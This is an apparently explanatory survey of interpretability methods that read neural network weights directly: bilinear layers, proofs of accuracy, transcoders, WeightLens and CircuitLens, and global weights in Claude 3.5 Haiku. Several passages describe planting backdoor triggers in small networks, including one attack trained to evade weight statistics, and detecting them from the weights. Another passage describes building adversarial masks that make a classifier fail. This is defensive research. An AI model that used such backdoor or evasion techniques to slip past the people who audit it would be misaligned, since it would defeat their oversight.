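The simplest case is a neuron that computes $x_1 x_2$, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Averaging the off-diagonal entries gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has eigenvalue 1/2 along (1, 1) and −1/2 along (1, −1). With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the decomposition is

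$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12 \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12 \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

For the input (3, 2) it gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. For (3, 0) it gives 9/4 − 9/4 = 0, because a single nonzero component activates both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel. A positive and a negative eigenvalue of similar size can indicate that the layer responds only when two features are present together, like an AND gate.

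The decomposition is exact and uses no data. In a model with 512 dimensions, it replaces 131,328 pairs of inputs per output direction with at most 512 eigenvectors, which helps only if a few of them account for most of the output. Because the input's projections onto the eigenvectors are squared, $x$ and $-x$ produce the same output unless the layer has biases, which add linear terms.

### Digits, clothes and adversarial masks

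Pearce and colleagues first trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For each class, they computed the interaction matrix of its logit and displayed the matrix's eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors, which they found less intuitive, mostly detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing model, the top eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

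Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. But the clear pictures depended partly on adding noise to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on odd pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. Inspecting the eigenvectors can therefore help detect overfitting.

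A better test is a network whose rule is already known. A public challenge asked researchers to find the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The labels depended on whether an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers combined several methods and needed the dataset and a hint. The eigenvector method can't handle the original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task. It had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector matched the hidden image. A single eigenvector captures both the image and its negative because squaring removes the sign.

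They also used the weights to make the digit classifier fail. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image would also activate overlapping eigenvectors, so they computed a mask that activates one of the top ten and gives exactly zero on the other nine. The mask doesn't look like a 3. Adding it to images lowered accuracy much more than adding a scrambled version did, and pushed the classifier towards answering 3. For the overfitted model, a mask confined to rarely used edge pixels also worked. They built the masks without training or running the model, which makes this a good example of using weights to predict how a model will behave on untried inputs.

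### Interactions between language features

The inputs and outputs of an MLP layer in a language model can't be read directly the way pixels and digits can, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both to get features. They then rewrote the tensor so that each entry links two input features to one output feature. Training the autoencoders uses data, but the interaction strengths come from the weights.

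Their main example comes from a 6-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple short stories. One output feature in layer 4 raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe" after words such as "not". Its largest interactions pair a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so both have to be present. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works much like the x₁x₂ example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions cancel, while adding a negation feature activates the positive one. When the output feature was active, these two eigenvectors predicted its activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations.

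Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, so their broader measurements matter more. They tested output features in the story model and in two models with 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. One eigenvector per feature gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These correlations are encouraging, but they cover only inputs on which the feature was already active, so they mainly measure how well the eigenvectors predict how strongly a feature fires, rather than whether it fires at all. The correlations were generally lower on the remaining inputs.

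The correlations also depend heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. A low correlation may therefore reflect undertrained features rather than a complicated layer.

### The price of a readable layer

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated layers they replace. Small models trained on stories needed 6% less data to reach the same loss with SwiGLU, the usual gated layer, than with bilinear layers. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

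*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinear function by default, and that these have no equivalent tensor, so a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues have some evidence that existing models can be converted instead. They tried only one schedule on one model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), gradually making its nonlinear gate linear during 400 million tokens of further training. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training, and the gap was still shrinking.

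### Attention, normalisation and depth

The eigenvector method covers one MLP layer at a time and leaves out attention and normalisation. It also needs meaningful output directions, which come from the logits in a shallow classifier but from autoencoders in the middle of a language model. Like singular vectors, the eigenvectors are orthogonal and can't overlap as features do, so one eigenvector may mix several meanings.

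Stacking layers brings back some of the original difficulty. One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two layers multiply up to four inputs together, and $L$ layers up to $2^L$. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) decomposed a three-layer classifier of photographed house numbers as a whole instead of layer by layer, and could discard about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. About 90% of the interaction strength in the first two layers involved the constant input that supplies the bias, so these layers were nearly linear. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to images, which looked like typical digits. The network reached 85.4% accuracy, against 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth. The researchers expect deeper models to have more complicated interactions, so the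 near-linearity may not hold in them.

Softmax attention doesn't fit the algebra, but researchers can also replace it with bilinear attention, which computes two attention patterns without a softmax and multiplies them entry by entry. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters. The version with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Bilinear attention also added about 10% more parameters, and smaller models did much worse with it. Riggs estimates that it could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention. These models also normalised their queries and keys, which still doesn't fit the algebra.

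In a model made entirely of such parts, some questions about all inputs can be answered exactly. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate from the weights how similar two models' outputs are, averaged over random Gaussian inputs. This similarity score is 1 only if the models compute the same function up to a positive scaling factor.

To test the score, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelling them 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. Comparing outputs on clean images barely distinguished the versions from before and after the backdoor. The average similarity within the two groups differed from the average similarity across them by only 0.09. With the score from the weights,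 this gap was 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the digit 9. The score therefore showed which output had changed without access to the trigger, but it didn't identify the diamond and required clean versions of the model for comparison. The researchers also applied the score to a two-layer language model, where it separated stages of training that other measures did not clearly distinguish.

### A guaranteed accuracy

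Correlations and pictures can support an explanation, but they don't guarantee anything about an untested input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs.

The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, are transformers with one attention head and no MLP layers. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and has to output the largest. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

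The weights show a simple algorithm. The head's QK table is close to rank one, with its largest singular value around 620 times the next. The main component depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the head attends mostly to the largest number. The OV table then copies that number. It does not copy some of the smallest numbers, but these are rarely the maximum of four.

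The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model. A shorter proof exploits how attention combines the numbers. Consider a wrong answer, and let $D$ be its logit minus the logit of the correct answer. Leaving aside the small effects of position,

$$D \sum_j e^{s_j} = \sum_j e^{s_j}(m_j + d),$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score of the $j$-th number, $m_j$ is how much attending to it favours the wrong answer, and $d$ is the contribution that bypasses the head. The sum on the left is positive, so the model avoids this error whenever the right side is negative. And the right side has a separate term for each number.

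Suppose the input is 5, 17, 60, 30. The proof keeps the maximum, 60, and the last number, 30, which supplies the query. Of the other two numbers, 5 and 17, one has a smaller term, and replacing that number with a copy of the other can only make the model's output worse. So if the model answers correctly on both 5, 5, 60, 30 and 17, 17, 60, 30, it must also be correct on the original input. The same checks cover many other inputs, so the proof needs to consider only combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the worst order of the numbers and looks up their effects in precomputed tables. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

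### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

The cubic proof uses about four million times fewer arithmetic operations than running every input, and it guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that use even fewer operations guarantee much lower accuracy, as these averages over the 151 models show.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
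| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified QK table, error bounded by singular values only | 2²² | 28.4% |

The model and its real accuracy stay the same across these proofs, but the guarantee falls because a shorter proof has to use the worst case for whatever it doesn't check. The sub-cubic proofs handle at most two numbers at a time, so they often have to take the worst cases of two parts of the calculation separately. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, with $y$ between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −10. Moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking worst cases avoids much of this loss and raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

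Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as setting every unexplained part to the value that hurts the model's performance most, which is stricter than an ordinary ablation. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better the closer a model's QK table was to a single component. This relationship was moderate even in the clearest case, where it explained about 41% of the variation, but it supports the idea that a more accurate explanation gives a better proof.

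Unexplained noise is the main obstacle. The QK table is a product of several matrices, including the embedding, query and key matrices. The researchers tried to replace each factor with its single largest component. Each replacement caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, a hundred independent errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors cancel in this model. The only way the researchers had to show this was to multiply out the full matrices, which they wanted to avoid.

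Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. They suggest using arguments about typical cases instead of worst cases, which would probably scale better but would give up the guarantee. Even in their small model, they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about the OV table.

### Proofs for networks with ReLU

Later work extended the approach to networks with nonlinear layers, mostly on mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that have one ReLU layer and learn to combine two permutations of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained such networks by different algorithms, but neither explanation produced a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found structure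 that both papers had missed. Proofs based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models, and were three times faster than checking every input.

The speed hardly matters here, since there are only 14,400 inputs. The proofs are more valuable as a test that doesn't rely on a researcher's judgement, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for assessing explanations found by any method. A poor guarantee is harder to interpret than a good one, because it may come from a wrong explanation or from a wasteful proof.

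Yip and colleagues went inside the ReLU layer of small transformers that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency $k$. A neuron responds to a wave in $a + b$ shifted by an angle $\phi$, and its effect on each possible answer $c$ is a wave shifted by $2\phi$. The angles are spread almost evenly, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral, with each neuron acting as one rectangle under the curve:

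$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. No single neuron computes this formula, but the neurons together do, for every input. The researchers bounded the difference between the neurons' sum and the integral directly from the weights, without running the model on all 3,481 possible inputs. They used a lenient standard, counting a bound as meaningful if the relative error was below 1. Even so, the result shows that a ReLU layer can have a short description if its neurons follow a regular pattern. The models were also easier to analyze than usual because their attention was constant.

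For all of these proofs, a person had to work out the algorithm and then write a proof for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the second step. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features each describe activations in several layers. The proposed proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and bounds the error from ignoring the rest. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. A training penalty raised this to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds were informative for individual MLP layers but too loose to guarantee anything about the full model.

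## Describing transcoder features from weights

Bilinear layers are easy to read by design, but using them requires training or converting a model first. Transcoders leave the model unchanged. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate one of the model's MLP layers, then read the transcoder's weights instead of the layer's.

### Replacing an MLP layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to trace connections between features through such a replacement. Their transcoder computes

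$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec},$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP layer and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature's row in $W_{enc}$ is its encoder vector $e$, which sets what it reads. Its column in $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector $d$, which sets what it writes. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x).$$

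The first term penalises differences between the transcoder's output and the original layer's output. The second penalises activation, so that only a few features are active at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In GPT-2 small, each transcoder has 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the MLP layer.

A sparse autoencoder has the same form but learns to rebuild its own input. It supplies features for one point in the model and doesn't describe how an MLP layer turns the features before it into the features after it. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames, just before the layer, activates some feature just after it. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that English surnames might activate the later feature too, and that Polish surnames might not activate it on other prompts. With autoencoders, the connection between the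 two features runs through the layer's nonlinear neurons, so the weights aren't enough to determine whether either is true.

Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as autoencoder features. The researchers looked at the texts that most activated 50 random features of each kind in Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each feature was. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders at preserving the model's predictions with few active features. This comparison may have slightly favored transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate only on them.

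### Splitting an attribution in two

The main benefit is a simple formula for how much one feature contributes to another. Take a target feature in a later layer, with encoder vector $e'$ and bias $b'$. Its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e' \cdot x' + b')$, where $x'$ is the residual stream at that layer. If the target is active, the ReLU changes nothing, and the bias is constant, so only $e' \cdot x'$ matters. The vector $x'$ is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so an earlier MLP layer with input $x$ contributes $e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. Replacing that layer by its transcoder gives, apart from another constant,

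$$e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e').$$

Source feature $i$ therefore contributes

$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e').$$

With a transcoder, the formula multiplies the source feature's activation by the virtual weight between the source and target features, so only the activation depends on the prompt. Without one, the usual formula multiplies the source's activation by the rate at which the target changes with the source, and that rate also depends on the prompt.

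The split is slightly less exact in a real model because the researchers account for normalisation by multiplying by a scaling factor measured on the prompt. The formula also covers only the direct path between two features. To trace longer paths, they find the features that contribute most to the target, then the features that contribute most to those, and so on, keeping only the strongest paths at each step.

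A similar formula works through an attention head. Suppose the head attends from token $t$ to an earlier token $s$ with attention $A_{ts}$. The contribution of token $s$ to the target feature is

$$A_{ts}\,\left(W_{OV}^\top e'\right) \cdot x_s,$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$ before the head. The vector $W_{OV}^\top e'$ works like an encoder vector for the earlier position, because it picks out whatever the head would turn into something the target reads. A source feature active at token $s$ therefore contributes $A_{ts}\, z_i \left(d_i \cdot W_{OV}^\top e'\right)$, and only the last factor is the same on every prompt.

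Suppose a head turns $(a, b)$ into $(b, 2a)$ and the target reads the first number. Then $W_{OV}^\top e' = (0, 1)$, since the first number of the head's output is the second number of its input. A source that writes $(3, 2)$ has a fixed connection of 2 to the target through this head. If the source's activation is 4 and the attention is 0.25, it contributes 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention from the prompt, as in an attribution graph.

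Similarly, multiplying a feature's encoder vector by every token's embedding gives a list of how much each token would directly contribute to the feature's activation, which the researchers call a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

### Guessing features without seeing the text

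A researcher who already knows which texts activate a feature can easily pick out weights that fit. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify nine random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, and read the texts only after settling on a guess. Until then, they could use anything computed from the weights, look up which prompts activated a feature, but only by number, and trace the contributions at each token position.

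One feature fired strongly at token 37 of prompt 5701. Two first-layer features at the same token contributed to its activation, and their de-embeddings consisted of variants of a semicolon. At the previous token, the contributing feature's top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1967. One token further back, the contributing feature had strong virtual weights from two first-layer features, one for eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. An earlier opening parenthesis also contributed. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. The text turned out to be "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the feature's other top examples were also mostly citations.

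First-layer features often stand for single tokens, so knowing which ones are active reveals much of the prompt. The researchers therefore did not let themselves use this information for seven of the nine features. They graded five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was the guess that a feature was largely uninterpretable but sometimes fired on Cyrillic text. In one failure, they connected a feature with phrases like "with a total estimated", but it responded to a much broader range of local contexts. Much of that feature's input came through attention heads, where the researchers generally found connections harder to interpret.

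One of the near misses shows a limit of the transcoders. The researchers guessed that a feature fires on past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it fires only on "caught", and mainly as a participle. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the preceding MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had lost much of the distinction, so an analysis of their weights would probably have missed it.

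These results are encouraging, but they cover only nine features, and the researchers graded their own guesses. The researchers also used activations to decide where to look, so the results don't show how well they would have guessed from the weights alone.

A second case study tests the fixed weights more clearly. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had found that the eleventh MLP layer was important for this. The researchers computed the fixed connections from first-layer features to eleventh-layer features through one attention head known to be involved. The strongest connections came from features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The most important eleventh-layer features promoted later years in the output and suppressed earlier ones, which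 was consistent with the years that the weights linked to each feature.

To check whether these features were enough, the researchers kept only a few and switched off the rest. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, but it took many more of the layer's own neurons to do the same. Performance fell sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer.

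### WeightLens, step by step

Tracing features by hand is slow. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues automated the part that relies on fixed weights and called it WeightLens. It works through the layers from first to last and does the following for each feature:

1. Multiply the encoder vector by the embedding of every token, as in a de-embedding, and keep the tokens whose scores are statistical outliers (an unusual number of standard deviations from the average).
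2. Multiply the encoder vector by the decoder vectors of all features in earlier layers, keep the outliers again, and add the tokens that already describe those features.
3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and drop the token if the feature stays inactive.
4. Multiply the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix and keep the outliers, which are the tokens the feature most strongly promotes in the output.

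A tool then merges forms of the same word. The basic description is a list of tokens, so writing it requires no language model. One extended version adds the promoted tokens, and the other has GPT-4o-mini summarise everything in a sentence. The scores were similar.

The third step uses inputs, so WeightLens isn't strictly a weights-only method, but it still takes far less compute than running a large body of text through the model. The step also limits what WeightLens can describe. It tests each token without context, so it can only confirm features that respond to particular tokens whatever comes before them.

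Many features do not meet this condition. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was highest in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle and partly recovered later. The researchers suspect this is because both models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which GPT-2 does not do. They also found that most features in one middle layer of Gemma depended heavily on context.

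### Descriptions from weights against descriptions from text

The researchers compared the quality of WeightLens's descriptions with that of two alternatives only for Gemma-2-2B, using about 250 features per layer. The alternatives came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, and MaxAct*, a method that shows a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Each comparison used four scores between 0 and 1. Clarity measures whether someone could use the description to write text that activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether the feature activates more on text that matches the description than on ordinary text. Purity falls if the feature also responds strongly to unrelated text. Faithfulness measures whether turning up the feature pushes the model's output towards the concept. The results for layer 21, where WeightLens did well, were as follows.

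| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| MaxAct* | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity in all ten layers tested, and the lowest purity. One would expect this from a list of tokens. It is easy to write text containing the word "all", but a feature that fires on "all" may also fire in contexts that the list leaves out.

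The results for responsiveness are less reliable because *Circuit Insights* contains two sets of scores that differ considerably for some layers. In layer 12, for example, WeightLens has a responsiveness of 0.13 in one table and 0.76 in another. The tables agree on which method has the best clarity and which has the worst purity, so those findings are more reliable.

Faithfulness was close to zero for almost every layer and method, so the descriptions are much more informative about what activates a feature than about how it affects the output. The researchers think faithfulness was low because similar concepts are spread over many features and layers, so changing a single feature has little effect.

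The comparison with activation-based methods applies to context-independent features, the ones WeightLens can describe. Activation-based descriptions also scored worse for context-dependent features, especially in layer 21, so these features are hard for both approaches. An activation-based method can at least try to describe them.

### The word "all" in Gemma

The researchers examined a layer-20 feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all". They compared its virtual weights with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". Besides edges that depended on the earlier words, the graph contained two of the strongest connections in the weights, from a layer-18 feature and a layer-16 feature, and a connection from a first-layer feature to the layer-18 feature. The overlap supports the assumption that unusually large virtual weights tend to matter in practice, but it comes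 from only one prompt, and the researchers do not claim that the same connections appear whenever "all" does.

The token scores for the same feature were meaningless. The tokens with the strongest direct connections included "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have nothing to do with "all" and didn't activate the feature when the researchers ran them through the model. In the attribution graph, the embedding of "all" contributed the most (8.91), followed by the layer-18 feature (8.03). The graph and the token scores may disagree partly because the embedding's contribution in the graph can include paths through attention heads, which a direct product of embedding and encoder leaves out.

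The token scores worked much better for the layer-18 feature. Its top tokens included "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt, the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to the feature, and the next largest source contributed 8.39. WeightLens can therefore describe the layer-20 feature indirectly, by discarding "Penh" and "Gaulle" in the third step and taking "all" from the description of the layer-18 feature.

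The check is important because features inherit descriptions in this way, so a wrong token accepted in an early layer can spread to many later features. The check works well for a layer-21 feature that responds to insects living on plants. One of this feature's strongest connections in the weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages, and the check removes the unrelated tokens.

But the check also discards some tokens that probably belong. A layer-3 feature in Gemma responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. It has a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", but WeightLens drops these words because they don't activate the matplotlib feature by themselves. WeightLens keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature and often appears in the texts that activate it most. The resulting description is correct but omits the plotting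 code.

### What CircuitLens adds

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens, which does use a dataset. It starts from texts that activate a feature and uses the formula for attention heads to find which earlier tokens contributed most. It then hides the other tokens, so only the pattern responsible for the activation remains. CircuitLens also has the model continue each text and checks whether the feature contributed to the words it produced.

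The first part is useful when the activating words have little in common. For example, one layer-12 feature in Gemma fires on many different nouns. The tokens that contributed through attention were mostly words like "the", "this" and "former", or earlier mentions of the same thing, which suggests that the feature marks references to something already mentioned. The second part helped with a layer-21 feature that fires on "on" and certain verbs. The feature mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which the activating words alone do not reveal.

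A feature may also fire for several unrelated reasons. CircuitLens groups the activating texts by the features and attention heads that contributed to each, rather than by what the texts are about. It puts two texts in the same group if they share a large part of their contributors. GPT-4o-mini then describes each group and merges the descriptions into one. The groups depend on the settings, so their number is not a reliable count of a feature's meanings. For a feature that responds to colours, one setting separated white clothing from green and black containers, and treated a grey mouse as an exception. The researchers thought a single group was clearer.

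CircuitLens scored higher on clarity than the two activation-based methods when it used the same large dataset. In layer 21, it scored 0.56, against 0.36 for Neuronpedia and 0.39 for MaxAct*. With a dataset about 150 times smaller, it still scored 0.52. In layer 12, however, no version scored above 0.27 for clarity. Adding the WeightLens tokens to the small-dataset CircuitLens descriptions usually improved them, so the two methods partly complement each other.

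CircuitLens can describe context-dependent features because it uses activations and attention from particular texts, but its descriptions may miss contexts not in the dataset.

### Training a language model to read weights

In WeightLens, people decide which products of weights to compute and how to interpret them. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead trains a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to take another network's weights as input and answer questions about that network.

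Each network given to the language model is a tiny one-layer transformer with an eight-dimensional residual stream and about 2,000 weights, excluding the embeddings, which are not part of the input. Each network learns a random assignment of 1,000 tokens to ten classes. To feed in the weights, the researchers convert every row of every matrix into a vector of the size Qwen uses for a token, and add a label for the matrix it came from.

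The first test was whether Qwen could learn to compute with the weights. It learned to multiply a matrix by a vector after about 2,200 training steps, having performed at chance for most of that time. It did not learn to compute a whole MLP layer in one go, and its accuracy stayed at 45%. The layer adds its output to its input, and a classifier that used only the input reached 45.1%, so Qwen was apparently also ignoring the weights and relying on the input.

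The researchers then had Qwen perform five matrix multiplications for each run of the small transformer, one at a time, while ordinary code did everything else, including the nonlinear steps and the additions. This combination predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy. The result shows that Qwen can extract usable numbers from the weights, but the code supplied the structure of the computation. Correct outputs also don't explain how the small transformer works, since running it directly gives the same outputs.

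The second experiment looked for backdoors, hidden rules that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears. The researchers trained Qwen to answer 17 fixed questions about networks, such as whether a network has dead neurons or how large its attention weights are, with short answers from a fixed list. The networks used for training had harmless defects, such as added noise or amplified attention weights, but no backdoors. One kind of defect was fairly similar to a backdoor, because the network had learned to give a particular class whenever a certain token appeared. This similarity makes the transfer to real backdoors less surprising.

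The researchers tested the oracle on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, combining its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score per network. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored network gets a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle averaged 0.93 over five runs on backdoors with the trigger at the first position, and it reached 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of attack. The results for each kind of attack, compared with two simple statistics of the weights, were as follows.

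| Attack | Total size of weights | Attention statistics | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| First position, trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| First position, much weaker backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistics combine the size and structure of the matrices that determine what the attention layer moves. They worked best on the simplest attack but were no better than chance on two of the others, while the oracle was more consistent. It is unclear which method did better on the simplest attack, because Kabra and colleagues report one result in which the attention statistics scored slightly higher than the oracle and another in which they scored much lower, at 0.752 compared with the oracle's 0.93.

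Other checks also suggest that the oracle mostly picks up on statistics. Starting its training from the version of Qwen that had learned to multiply matrices lowered the overall score from 0.81 to 0.73. The oracle did better on triggers at the first position, but about as well as guessing on the weaker backdoor. A linear classifier on Qwen's early layers already reached 0.88, compared with 0.93 at the end of the network. Setting any one type of matrix to zero lowered the score by at most 0.04, so no single type was essential.

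Kabra and colleagues did not train a smaller, ordinary classifier on the same defective networks as a control, so it isn't clear that the detector needs a language model.

The oracle predicts properties of a network without explaining its computation. It may answer "yes" when asked whether a network has learned a shortcut for a specific input, but it doesn't identify the input or trace how the network responds to it. It could hardly name the trigger, because it isn't given the embeddings and can only choose from a fixed list of answers. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than the mechanism. At the threshold where it detects 94% of the backdoors with a trigger at the first position, it also flags one in five clean networks, and its answers give little help in distinguishing these from the backdoored ones.

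## Global weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The transcoder studies described so far covered models no larger than Gemma-2-2B. Ameisen and colleagues applied the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to 18L, the small 18-layer model from the "DAG" example. They mostly study attribution graphs for single prompts, but the features in those graphs also have fixed connections, which the researchers call global weights.

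### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Models often strengthen the same piece of information in many layers in a row, so a set of separate transcoders needs a nearly identical feature in each of those layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single feature instead. The feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for the output of every later MLP layer. The CLT's approximation of MLP layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all features that read at that layer or earlier:

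$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. As with an ordinary transcoder, training penalises both the error and the number of active features. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalised error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its error was higher, at 21.7%.

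The virtual weight between two features has to take all these decoders into account. If the source reads at layer $\ell_s$ and the target at a later layer $\ell_t$, it is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Suppose the source reads at layer 1 and writes (1, 0) to layer 1, (2, 1) to layer 2 and (0, 4) to layer 3. A target at layer 3 with encoder (1, 1) reads the residual stream before the third MLP layer adds its output, so only the first two vectors count. They add up to (3, 1), and the virtual weight is 4. For a target at layer 4 with the same encoder, the sum is (3, 5) and the weight is 8.

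On a real prompt, a source can influence a target along three kinds of path:

- On a direct path, the source writes to the residual stream and the target reads the result at the same token position.
- On an attention path, one or more heads carry what the source wrote to the target's position (or back to the same position), and the target reads it there.
- On an indirect path, the source changes the activation of other CLT features, which then influence the target.

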